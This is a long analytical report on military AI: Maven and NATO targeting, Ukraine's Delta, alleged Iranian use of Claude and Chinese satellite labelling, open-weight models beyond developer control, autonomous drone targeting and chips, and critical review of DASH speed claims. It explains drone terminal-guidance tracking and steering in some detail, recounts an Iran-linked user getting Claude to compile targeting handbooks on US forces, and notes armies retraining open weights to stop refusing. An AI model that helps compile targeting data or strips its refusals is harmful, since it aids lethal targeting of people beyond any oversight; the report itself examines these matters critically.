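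Chinese military researchers have published doubts as well as praise. Experts at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy wrote that DeepSeek's R1 model is too large for small unmanned vehicles. They considered V3 more suitable but warned that it sometimes gives unstable advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Cheung and Lau describe V3 as the more compact of the two, but DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and both have the same number of parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts), so the comparison may concern smaller versions. The warning about targets does not depend on the model's size. Other researchers reported small test samples and delays that varied when the network was under strain.

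The institutions that support DeepSeek generally want oversight that keeps authority with people. But what researchers recommend does not establish who must approve a target in a PLA command post, or how long that person has to decide.

### Ukraine and NATO: shared maps and a bought system

Both sides in Ukraine use AI to process data and select targets, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Ukrainian volunteers and the defence ministry developed Delta, Ukraine's main command software. It puts reports from drones, satellites, sensors and soldiers on one map that units can open on ordinary phones, tablets and laptops. Part of it runs on cloud servers abroad, which Russian missiles cannot easily reach. A vision tool connected to Delta marks vehicles in drone video.

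Typically, a drone crew spots a vehicle and marks it on the map. A commander sees the mark, checks what friendly forces are nearby and assigns the target to a gun or an attack drone. An artillery crew might then calculate its aim with Kropyva, a separate program that runs on a tablet. People choose the target and give the order, and the software mainly saves them from relaying positions by radio and retyping them. The civilian contribution is mostly hardware and hosting, not a frontier model. Drones that steer themselves onto a target are a separate development.

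NATO instead bought a complete system, a version of Palantir's Maven, for the command that runs the alliance's operations. Its communications agency, NCIA, completed the purchase on 25 March 2025. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) lists targeting, planning, combining intelligence and speeding up decisions among the system's purposes, and language models among its components, but does not name any model. NATO acquired the system six months after stating the requirement, one of the fastest purchases in its history, partly because it bought from Palantir without a competition. According to Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, a representative of NATO's military headquarters in Belgium justified the choice by saying that Maven was already active in nine member countries.

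Learning to use Maven took longer. NATO staff first included it in an exercise in May 2025, and the colonel in charge of introducing it described a larger exercise later that year as its first real test. In August 2025, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre described Maven as deployed across the operations command in *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025). Yet in March 2026 Vice Admiral James Morley told Janes (2026) that it was installed at the Belgian headquarters and at a joint command in the Netherlands, and that his own command in Norfolk, Virginia, would start receiving it in April or May. "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us," he said.

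AIN's *NATO acquires the Palantir military AI system* (2025) reports that the system is in active use in Ukraine. Palantir has supplied software to Ukraine since 2022, but that may be a different product from NATO's. NATO's announcements concern headquarters and exercises and do not specify who must approve a target that Maven proposes.

### Did Iran use commercial models to find US bases?

Homeland Security Newswire reported that Iran had recently used commercial AI models to find and target US bases. Several published accounts could be the basis for this claim, but each supports only part of it.

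Anthropic reported the best-documented case in September 2026. An Iran-linked user had directed Claude to develop targeting recommendations against US naval forces in the region. With Claude's help, the user wrote a program that gathered public information into "targeting handbooks", which included the transponder codes of ships and aircraft, scripts for searching commercial satellite images, and a list of US personnel taken from the captions of military photographs. Anthropic banned the account and informed the US government. It did not name the group or say who received the handbooks, and Mint's *US-Iran war* notes that nothing in Anthropic's report indicates that the work led to an attack.

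All of this material was already public, so Claude helped by collecting and organising it quickly. Nikita Shah of CSIS told CBS News that Iran was using AI to improve methods it already had. Iranians cannot open Claude accounts directly, but they can get around the block with a foreign phone number and software that hides their location.

MizarVision, a Chinese company, used AI software to label aircraft and missile defences in satellite images of US bases in the Middle East, drawing on both Western and Chinese data, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Sherman's *Iran War Shows Adversaries Can Exploit Big Data, Too* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that it was one of several Chinese companies, some with links to the PLA, selling information on US movements. In April ABC News reported, citing US defence intelligence, that Iranian forces used MizarVision's images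 to refine their targeting, according to Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases*.

On 8 May, the US State Department imposed sanctions on MizarVision and three other organisations, saying that satellite imagery and analysis had enabled Iranian strikes. The accusation comes from one side in the war, but if it is right, Iran benefited from commercial AI without operating any. The three Chinese companies on the sanctions list had published their findings on open platforms, according to International Business Times UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops*, so Iran needed no special access.

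The Financial Times' *How Iran's military harnesses ChatGPT* is the closest match to the original claim. It reports signs that Iran "may have used rudimentary AI" in planning strikes across the Gulf, which is much more cautious than the version in Homeland Security Newswire. Iran may also have located US troops without an AI model. Central Command has received several reports of an adversary using commercial location data, the kind that phone apps and advertisers collect, to target or watch its personnel. It did not name the adversary, but Sherman thinks it was probably Iran.

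An Iran-linked user used Claude to study US ships, and Iran probably used images of US bases that a Chinese company had labelled with AI. Nobody has publicly established that Iran's armed forces used a commercial language model to find a base that they then struck.

### What open-weight models change

Anthropic could stop the Iran-linked user because Claude runs on servers that Anthropic or its partners control, so the company can search requests for misuse, refuse them or close an account. Developers of open-weight models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama instead publish the weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. Anyone with suitable computers can download the weights and run the model privately.

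Once an army has its own copy of a model, the developer cannot see what the army asks it or withdraw it. The army can also retrain its copy on military documents, as the ChatBIT researchers did, or train it to stop refusing certain requests. Meta responded to the news about ChatBIT by saying that its terms did not permit the PLA to use its models, but it could not shut them off. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) expected Iran to prefer downloadable models because they come with "no kill switch, no logging, and no terms of service". She was discussing hacking, but the same reasoning applies to a headquarters that wants to keep its target lists secret.

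A ban can achieve little when the software runs on a local model, as two of Anthropic's cases show. The Chinese researcher who wrote the air defence software also ran another model on an internal network and connected the software to it. Anthropic did not name that model, but closing the Claude account would not have disabled it. In Mali, a developer used Claude to help build a phone surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The finished platform ran on local models at the customer's site, and Anthropic acknowledged that its ban disrupted the developer's work but not the platform. The same project can therefore use a hosted model to help write its software and a local open-weight model to run inside it.

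Armed forces with nothing to hide also have reasons to want this independence. A downloaded model automatically satisfies the NSPM-11 rule against suppliers switching systems off. It also stays the same until its owner replaces it, so testers know the version they examined is the one in use. But the army has to supply the chips, find the faults and install any corrections itself. The army also decides alone whether a person must approve what the model proposes, because the developer cannot see the model in use and so cannot enforce such a condition.

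## How do civilian chips move decisions onto the weapon?

A small civilian computer on board a drone can take over when the pilot's radio link fails. Usually a person has already picked the target and the computer only steers towards it. But the same computer can run software that picks a target itself, and Ukrainian investigators say they have found such software in Russian drones.

### Why jamming pushes computing onto the drone

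The pilot of an attack drone watches video from its camera and sends back steering commands, usually by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, so the picture breaks up and the commands stop arriving. Unless the drone can steer itself, it crashes or drifts off course. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, often as the drone descends for its attack. Jammers can also block satellite navigation, so some drones find their way by comparing the ground below with stored images.

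One way to counter jamming is to connect the pilot to the drone by a fibre-optic cable, which unspools as the drone flies. A jammer cannot affect the cable, so the pilot stays in control, but the cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag. Another way is to put the computing on board the drone. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, this could let both armies get round jamming, rely on fewer operators and make decisions faster.

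Jamming is a good reason to move steering onto the drone, but a weaker reason to move the choice of target there, because a pilot can often mark the target before the link fails. The pressure to let the drone choose is greater on long flights, where the link may fail before any target comes into view. For those flights, planners can either send the drone to fixed coordinates, which is little use against a target that has moved, or let software look for a target when the drone arrives.

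### Terminal guidance, step by step

Terminal guidance begins while the pilot's link to the drone still works. The pilot flies towards a vehicle and marks it on the screen with a box. The software stores features of the image inside the box, including shape, edges and brightness.

When the next video frame arrives, perhaps a thirtieth of a second later, the software searches near the box's last position for the best match to the stored picture and moves the box there. It also updates the picture, because the vehicle looks bigger as the drone approaches and its outline changes as it turns.

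The software then converts the box's position into a steering command. Suppose the picture is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 90 degrees, and the vehicle is 64 pixels right of centre. The vehicle is then about 6 degrees to the right of where the camera points, so the drone turns right. A drone that always points straight at a moving vehicle ends up chasing it from behind. Better software measures how fast the angle to the vehicle is changing and turns the drone until the angle stops changing, because the two will collide if the angle stays the same while the distance shrinks.

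This cycle repeats until impact. The software only follows a pattern, so it does not need to identify the target as a lorry. If the pilot marks an ambulance by mistake, the software will follow it in the same way.

The pilot has chosen this particular object and decided to attack it. If the link fails, the pilot loses the chance to call off the attack in the last seconds, when the camera gives its sharpest view. A pilot who sees a child beside the vehicle at that point cannot stop the attack.

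### When the drone searches for its own target

A drone that searches an area may steer the same way, but its software draws the first box. Before launch, someone gives the drone an area and a list of object types, such as trucks or fuel tanks. On arrival, a vision model scores everything in each frame against the list. When a score is high enough, the software draws a box around the object and starts tracking it. Such a drone fits the US definition of an autonomous weapon system.

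People still decide where and when to send the drone and what kinds of object it should attack, but no person decides whether a particular truck is military, whether the people beside it are soldiers, or whether the drone should leave it alone. An attack can also fall between the two types, with a person choosing a site and the software choosing an object there.

| Type of attack | What a person decides | What the software decides | Last chance to stop it |
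|---|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting | The target and the steering | Little or nothing | Until impact, if the link works |
| Terminal guidance | The particular object | The steering | Until the link fails |
| Chosen site, software picks the object | The site and the types of object | Which object at the site, and the steering | Before launch, if the drone has no link |
| Area search | The area, the time and the types of object | Whether anything there is a target, which one to hit, and the steering | Before launch, if the drone has no link |

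### What a $249 computer can run

Investigators have repeatedly found the Jetson Orin in Russian weapons, a computer Nvidia makes for robots and other machines that process camera images. Versions start at $249, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. By Nvidia's specifications, the $249 kit performs up to 67 trillion simple operations a second and draws 7 to 25 watts, while the largest Orin module reaches 275 trillion and draws up to 60 watts. A data-centre chip such as Nvidia's H100 can draw 700 watts and costs tens of thousands of dollars. Reports on the Russian weapons often name only the Orin family, so the computing power inside each weapon is uncertain.

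Small vision models fit on this hardware. A compact object detector has about three million parameters and needs roughly nine billion operations per frame. At 30 frames a second, it uses less than 1% of the cheapest kit's peak computing speed, although real software never reaches that peak. The US-designed Hornet drone used in Ukraine can strike at 200 km/h, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. At that speed, a drone moves less than two metres between frames.

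Language models are much larger and slower. Frontier models do not fit in the kit's memory. A model with eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes up about 4 gigabytes, or half the memory, even after heavy compression. The chip has to read almost all of that data to produce each token, and its memory supplies about 100 gigabytes a second, so the model can write at most about 25 tokens a second. Even at that speed, a 50-token answer would take two seconds, during which the Hornet would travel more than 100 metres.

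Guidance needs the target's updated position many times a second, and a vision model supplies this directly. A small open-weight language model could still handle slower tasks on board, such as interpreting an instruction before the attack, but accounts of the Russian drones describe image recognition, not language models.

### How much does guidance improve the hit rate?

Kirichenko (2025) reported the best-known figure in the US Army War College's online journal. He wrote that AI had raised the accuracy of first-person-view drones, small drones whose pilots see through the onboard camera, from 30–50% to around 80%. If that is right, a unit that needed 20 to 33 drones for ten hits would now need about 13.

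The method behind this claimed figure is unclear, so it should not count as a measured result. The Washington Times (2025) also cited a CSIS report that onboard navigation and targeting could greatly increase accuracy, but warned that the figures were projections, not battlefield results.

The hit rate depends heavily on which drones are counted. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, loses 60 on the way and hits the target with 32 of the remaining 40. The hit rate is 80% among drones that reached the target area, but only 32% among all those launched. A fair test would compare flights with guidance on and off, using the same type of drone under similar jamming, and would count every launch. Even then, a hit means only that the drone struck the object the pilot or software selected.

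The use of AI drones has grown. The Institute for the Study of War found that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using them at scale in early June 2025. By January 2026, front-line units were increasingly using drones that could complete an attack without an operator, according to Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* report. In Channel 24's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, Danylo Polozhukho, a major in a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that his unit's drones lock onto targets and steer themselves over the last metres, but that the unit does not use drones that choose their own targets.

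### Ukraine's ten-drone test

In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told *New Scientist* about a test in which drones had killed Russian soldiers without a human in the loop. The test was about two years earlier, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine. Ten quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which they searched an area and attacked any targets they found. They sent back no video, and nobody could recall them.

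Kokhanovskyy said piloted drones later inspected the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. The developers concluded that their drones had killed the soldiers, but this was an active front line, where artillery or another drone could have done so. Channel 24 noted that nobody had published a recording of the attack, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) added that Kyiv had not confirmed the test and was unlikely to. Kokhanovskyy also works in the industry that would sell such drones, which is another reason for caution.

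If the account is accurate, people chose the area and the time, and software chose every target there. The account gives no useful hit rate, because nobody has said how many targets were in the area or what happened to each drone. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) pointed out that it is also unclear how well the drones performed compared with human pilots.

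Ukraine's rules bar AI from making the final decision to attack, which helps explain why the test was not repeated. Kokhanovskyy would like them relaxed, and other officials at the event said the government was discussing this with defence companies. Yet Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, told the *New York Times* that Ukraine had recently tested its own fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. No deaths from those attacks have been reported.

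### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48, near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation of the strike. Russian operators sent the drone to the gas station, but Ukrainian officials and drone experts concluded that software was meant to choose the exact object to hit there, such as a propane tank.

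Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* attributes this judgement to the drone's Nvidia chip, its cameras and its apparent lack of an antenna. Those facts alone would not prove it. Nobody could steer a drone without an antenna, but it might simply be flying to fixed coordinates. The chip is weak evidence because a Jetson can also assist a human pilot. UAS Vision's *Russia’s New AI Shahed‑136 Drone Uses NVIDIA Jetson Orin AI Processor* describes a long-range drone that carried both a Jetson and a radio modem, through which an operator could steer it from up to 150 kilometres away.

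The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The data on its computer was not encrypted, so experts could read the stored terrain images and the code, which they said listed the kinds of object the drone would attack. These findings gave the investigators better evidence for the claim that the software could choose a target by itself.

Ukrainian experts, who work for one side in the war, did the analysis. Reporters photographed the Nvidia modules in two other recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the modules were Jetson Orins. The *Times* article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

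Tom's Hardware reported that the drone missed its target when it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near three people sheltering below. People had already decided to attack a gas station in a city. The software may have selected a propane tank, but there is no evidence that it selected the three people. A pilot with a working link might have avoided the building, called off the attack, or flown the drone into the tanks.

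Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes an earlier Russian drone, the V2U, which lacked the parts needed for operator control and appeared to choose its own targets. V2Us also carried visual markings that seemed to help them fly as a group without radio.

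In response, Zaporizhzhia's defenders have propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to try to confuse the cameras' image recognition. They have also hung about 240 miles of anti-drone netting.

### How the chips reach Russia

Ukrainian investigators have linked the Jetson Orin to four Russian weapon families: the Molniya, the V2U, an upgraded Shahed and the S-71M cruise missile. In the newsletter article *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, the commentator Jackson (2026) also counted nine Nvidia entries in Ukraine's public database of foreign weapon parts. Each entry records a type of component in a weapon, so the count does not show how many modules Russia has.

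Jackson notes that Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in March 2022. It started mass-producing Orin modules later that year, so the ones in the weapons are unlikely to be left over from legal sales to Russia. They probably passed through distributors or second-hand sellers in other countries.

Some of the circuit boards that carry Nvidia chips in Russian drones appear to come from China. The V2U's Jetson sat on a board from the Chinese company Leetop, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*. The *New York Times* found a "Made in China" stamp on the board holding the Nvidia chip in the drones it examined, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. This evidence shows where the boards were made, but not who sent them to Russia or whether the manufacturers knew they would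 end up there.

An Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the modules are "consumer-grade products sold to students, developers, and startups". The company said it does not sell them in Russia or design them for military purposes, and that many resellers offer used ones. It added that it cannot track products after sale but would act if it found a customer violating US export controls.

### What export controls cover

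US export controls restrict chip sales in two ways. One set of rules limits which countries can buy the most powerful chips. Tom's Hardware reported that these rules cover data-centre chips but not modules such as the Jetson Orin. US law separately bars exports to Russia for military use, whatever the chip's power. A distributor can therefore buy Jetsons legally in a third country, but anyone who then sends them to a Russian weapons maker breaks the law.

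Data-centre chips are easier to control, but still hard. They are expensive, and training a large model takes thousands of them working together in a building with a large power supply. Yet Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. He blamed a complicated supply chain in which Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell the machines to data centres and cloud companies.

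A drone needs only one module, which is smaller than a bank card. At the lowest price, computers for 1,000 drones would cost $249,000, and buyers could spread the order across many shops. Students and robot makers place similar orders, so a small purchase raises little suspicion. Nvidia has developed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect diverted chips, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. Such remote monitoring would not work on a module that never connects to a network, such as one in a drone with no antenna.

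In late November, US officials were considering tighter rules for Jetson modules but had not decided which models to include, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia’s Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026). Controls could raise prices and force weapons makers to adapt their software to other chips. EconoTimes noted that Chinese alternatives may perform worse, but steering a drone takes so little computing power that a weaker chip could be enough. Civilian robot makers would face the same switching costs, and the rules would not reach modules already on the second-hand market.

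In August, after the reports on the Russian drones, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Huang to testify about how Nvidia monitors the use of its products, according to IANS's *US Senator calls for Congressional action over reports of Nvidia chips*. By the time he appeared in December, attention had shifted to a scandal over data-centre chips smuggled to China. The committee's notice for the hearing did not list the Jetson proposal.

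## How much time do the systems save, and who measured it?

In US Air Force experiments in 2025, software produced attack plans in under a minute, while trained crews took about 19 minutes. The best-known figures from the war with Iran count the targets that US forces struck. People often cite these figures as evidence of the software's speed, but they do not measure time saved. Nearly all the figures come from the armed forces, or from officials and contractors who worked on the systems.

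### The main claims

Proposed targets are those that software or an analyst has put forward, and struck targets are those that forces have attacked. Capacity is the number of targets a system could process in a day if people and weapons kept up. A headquarters could have the capacity for 5,000 targets a day but propose 1,000 and strike 300.

Two of the Maven claims in the table below predate the war. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported the comparison between 20 people and 2,000. The claim that Maven cuts hours to minutes comes from *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025), a speech Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth gave as head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which then ran Maven's vision models.

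| Claim | Who made it | Task measured | Comparison used | Outside check reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 targets struck in 24 hours | General Dan Caine, March 2026 | Strikes on the first day of the Iran war | None given | None |
| Over 13,000 targets struck in 38 days | Central Command and Caine, April 2026 | Strikes in the whole campaign | None given | None |
| 5,000 targets in a day | Katrina Manson's book on Maven, as cited by Kane and Chaudhry | Unclear, probably capacity | Apparently 1,000 a day | None |
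| Targeting ten times faster with computer vision, and five times faster again with language models | Unnamed NGA official in the same book | "Targeting speed", undefined | Work without these tools | None |
| Hours cut to minutes | Whitworth, May 2025 | Detection to attack, by one targeting cell in one exercise | The cell's earlier times | None |
| 20 people match 2,000 | Probasco, from interviews in 2023–24 | A targeting cell's performance in exercises | A US cell in the 2003 Iraq war | Her team watched one exercise |
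| DASH 1: decisions seven times faster | US Air Force, June 2025 | Listing possible actions | Crews without the tools | None |
| DASH 2: recommendations sixteen times faster | US Air Force, September 2025 | Matching weapons to targets | Crews without the tools | A reporter watched part of it |
| DASH 3: under a minute, against 19 minutes | US Air Force, January 2026 | Drafting courses of action | Crews without the tools | None |
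| MASH: five or six tasks in the time of one | An Air Force captain, June 2026 | Three planning steps together | His team a week earlier | None |

### What the Iran figures count

Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the first-day figure at a press conference on 2 March 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. Central Command (CENTCOM) published the campaign total on 6 April in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). Both figures count targets struck, not targets that Maven proposed or individual strikes. The number of strikes may be different, because one target may take several bombs and one aircraft may hit several targets. Kane and Chaudhry nevertheless give 13,000 as the number of strikes.

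Two earlier fact sheets show that the pace of strikes fell during the war. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) reports about 6,000 targets struck, and its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) reports more than 11,000. After the first day, US forces therefore struck roughly 420 targets a day until day 13, 310 a day until day 29 and 220 a day until day 38. These rates are approximate because CENTCOM rounded its counts. Maven presumably did not become slower, so something else probably determined the pace, such as the number of worthwhile targets left or the supply of weapons.

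Montgomery estimated that US forces were processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them. CENTCOM's count gives an average of about 460 struck a day over the first 13 days, so either forces struck slightly fewer than half of the thousand or his estimate was somewhat high. He also told CBS News that the time until the next strike was "potentially under four hours", where the work used to take days.

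Comparisons with earlier wars are hard to reconcile. CSIS described the first day's 1,000 targets as ten times what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But if US forces reached nearly half the 2026 pace in 2003, fourteen years before Project Maven began, they were already capable of far more than a tenth of it.

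The claim of 5,000 targets in a day may be an estimate of capacity. It cannot refer to strikes in Iran, where the total reached only about 6,000 after 13 days. Kane and Chaudhry took the claim from Manson's book, which came out within weeks of the start of the war. The unnamed NGA official's figures, which CSIS took from the same book, could explain the number. If staff could process 100 targets a day without AI, a tenfold gain would give 1,000, and a further fivefold gain would give 5,000. Neither CSIS nor Kane and Chaudhry set out this calculation.

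The "hours to minutes" claim comes from Whitworth. He said that one targeting cell had made this reduction in the time between first detecting something and attacking it during a recent exercise, but he did not name the unit or give exact times. He gave exact figures for a smaller task. In three tests during exercises in 2024, two other tools cut the time needed to request a satellite image from 60 minutes to five.

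### Twenty people and the work of two thousand

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised finding targets, checking that they were lawful, ranking them and assigning them to units. They began with simulations and ended by firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reported in 2024 that the corps, with about 20 people, had matched the targeting cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. Many regard that cell, which had more than 2,000 staff, as the most efficient in US military history.

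Probasco studied how the corps and its suppliers built the software, and she left out operational details because the system was in use. Her team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors without naming them, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. She did not report how many targets either cell handled, how long each target took or how many mistakes the cells made, so readers can't tell what it means for one cell to match the other.

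The conditions also differed, because the 2003 cell worked in a real war against an enemy who could hide, move and shoot back. Practice targets make the work easier, and mistakes about them do not kill anyone.

The two staff counts may not cover the same jobs. Probasco did not break down what the 2,000 people did, and the 20 do not include everyone whose work the cell depended on. At least 21 software companies, and perhaps as many as 70, helped develop the system, which engineers updated in 90-day cycles. Some of the saving may also have come from features other than AI. Maven gave artillery staff direct access to satellite images and let them send requests electronically, which would have saved time even if analysts had marked every image by hand.

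Others repeated the claim in stronger terms without adding any measurements. Whitworth said in 2025 that the corps had managed to "match and even exceed" the 2003 cell, and CSIS called the comparison the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity. Probasco and Whitworth also reported the army's goal for units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target.

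The corps's work for Ukraine gives a rough idea of its output in a real war. From 2022 it used Maven to pass the locations of possible Russian targets to Ukrainian forces, who decided which to strike. It shared 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest, according to Kraus (2026) in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book. Kraus also raised the possibility that military sources had given Manson a curated view of the project.

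### The DASH experiments

The most detailed public measurements come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each round, software teams have about two weeks to build a tool for one small part of command. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft from the ground or from a command plane, then use the tools in a simulated battle in Las Vegas.

In **DASH 1**, held in April 2025, four industry teams and one Air Force team had to work out which actions, such as an attack, a rescue or a delivery of supplies, were possible, permissible and desirable in response to something on the battlefield. US and Canadian crews worked through one scenario without help, then used the tools in a similar one. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports that the average decision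 took a seventh of the time with the tools. It also reports that the tools responded to more than twice as many problems as the crews did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate.

This before-and-after comparison is better evidence than an unsupported claim of speed, but the crews always worked without the tools first. They may have been faster the second time partly because they had practised. Having half of the crews start with the tools would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the tools.

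**DASH 2** followed in July 2025 with six industry teams and one from the Air Force. The tools had to choose the best available weapons for a given target, including weapons from other services. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the tools answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as crews without them. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem.

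No commander can read 300 options during a battle, so the quality of the top few matters more than the total number. The tools ranked their suggestions, but the Air Force did not publish how often the first choice would have worked. It did report that about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and that correcting one algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

Estimates of the time saved in DASH 2 depend on the calculation. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, said the tools made recommendations 16 times faster, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Major General Robert Claude said that people took about 16 minutes to write three plans, while AI wrote ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates this as 400 times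 faster per plan. The total time, for ten plans instead of three, fell by a factor of 120. None of these figures is known to include the time a person needs to read the plans and choose one.

The general added that not all the AI's plans would have worked. He blamed the two-week deadline for the errors, which were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. A battle manager told DefenseScoop, whose reporter watched part of the event, that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. The Air Force asked that the companies not be named, so buyers and outside researchers cannot link the results to a product.

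**DASH 3** was under way in September 2025, again with seven teams, and with crews from the United States, Canada and Britain. This time the tools had to draft complete courses of action. For a bomber, for example, this meant planning its route, refuelling, intelligence support and protection from air defences. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reported these results:

| | Time to produce courses of action | Share judged workable |
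|---|---|---|
| Crews without AI | About 19 minutes | 48% |
| AI tools | Under one minute | 97% for the best tool |

The comparison favours the software because it sets the best tool's score, 97%, against what appears to be a typical score for the crews, 48%. Henley did not say what the tools scored on average, how many plans were judged or who judged them. The crews may also have scored low because the work was unfamiliar. In DASH 2, one battle manager said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' weapons.

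The organisers saw no hallucinations (answers the software had made up). Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this with the subtle errors in other recent Air Force tests. But the simulation could not fully include weather, so staff announced airfield closures and delays themselves. DASH 3 was therefore a limited test of the kind of mistake the general had described two months after DASH 2. One participant called some of the results "about 80% solutions", useful as a starting point. A planner who has to repair such a draft loses some of the time the software saved.

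In May 2026 the Air Force combined all three tasks in an experiment called **MASH**. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports Captain Adam Sochia as saying that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one assignment a week earlier, and could complete five or six in that time with the tools. This is one officer's account, and his team also had a week's practice. The gain he described is smaller than the sixteenfold figure for DASH 2, as one would expect when people have to carry an assignment through several steps. Ohlund told reporters that analysis of the data was still going on (DefenseScoop, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

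*DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reported the end of another DASH round in September 2026. The official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley), has no figures for speed or quality. The Air Force's own research laboratory helped run that round and analysed the results. Neither Henley nor DefenseScoop reported an independent evaluation of any round.

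### The case for the gains

Armed forces collect far more information than people can examine. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that before such tools existed, staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If he is roughly right, software that gathers the data gives them much more time for analysis, even if it recommends no targets.

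The time saved matters most when a target, such as a missile launcher, may move within hours. More than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets in Iran were dynamic, meaning they emerged during operations, according to Caine's figures in LatestLY. In Ukraine, Ukrainian forces sometimes acted within seconds of US staff finding something, Manson said in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*. US officials argue that choosing new targets quickly stopped Iran from rebuilding what it had lost, Klare reported.

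Air defence can leave people even less time to decide. Aaron McLean, a CBS News analyst, said that when hundreds of drones and missiles arrive within a few hours, no human team can decide which to intercept, when and with what.

A faster planner can also consider more possibilities. In DASH 2, a sergeant who would normally have sent a crewed reconnaissance aircraft realised that a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. This benefit would remain even if the final decision took as long as before.

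Palantir's chief executive said in 2024 that Maven had "really changed the history of the world". Kraus called this corporate hyperbole but accepted that Maven had made a real contribution to Ukraine's defence.

### From faster processing to military advantage

Much of the work behind the first day of strikes in Iran took place before the war. Caine said the day followed "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning", according to the Lokmat Times (2026). AI may have helped staff prepare the target list, but the number of targets struck in 24 hours mainly measures how quickly forces could attack targets already on it. About 9,000 of the targets in the whole campaign were not dynamic, but staff may have added some of these during the war, so the figure may not match the number on the list at the start.

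The number of aircraft and weapons matters too. More than 100 aircraft took part in the opening attack, along with ships firing cruise missiles. Half as many aircraft with the same software would have struck fewer targets. Similarly, Kraus noted that Ukrainian forces found it easier to hit the targets Maven had helped find after the United States sent them HIMARS, a truck-mounted launcher for guided rockets.

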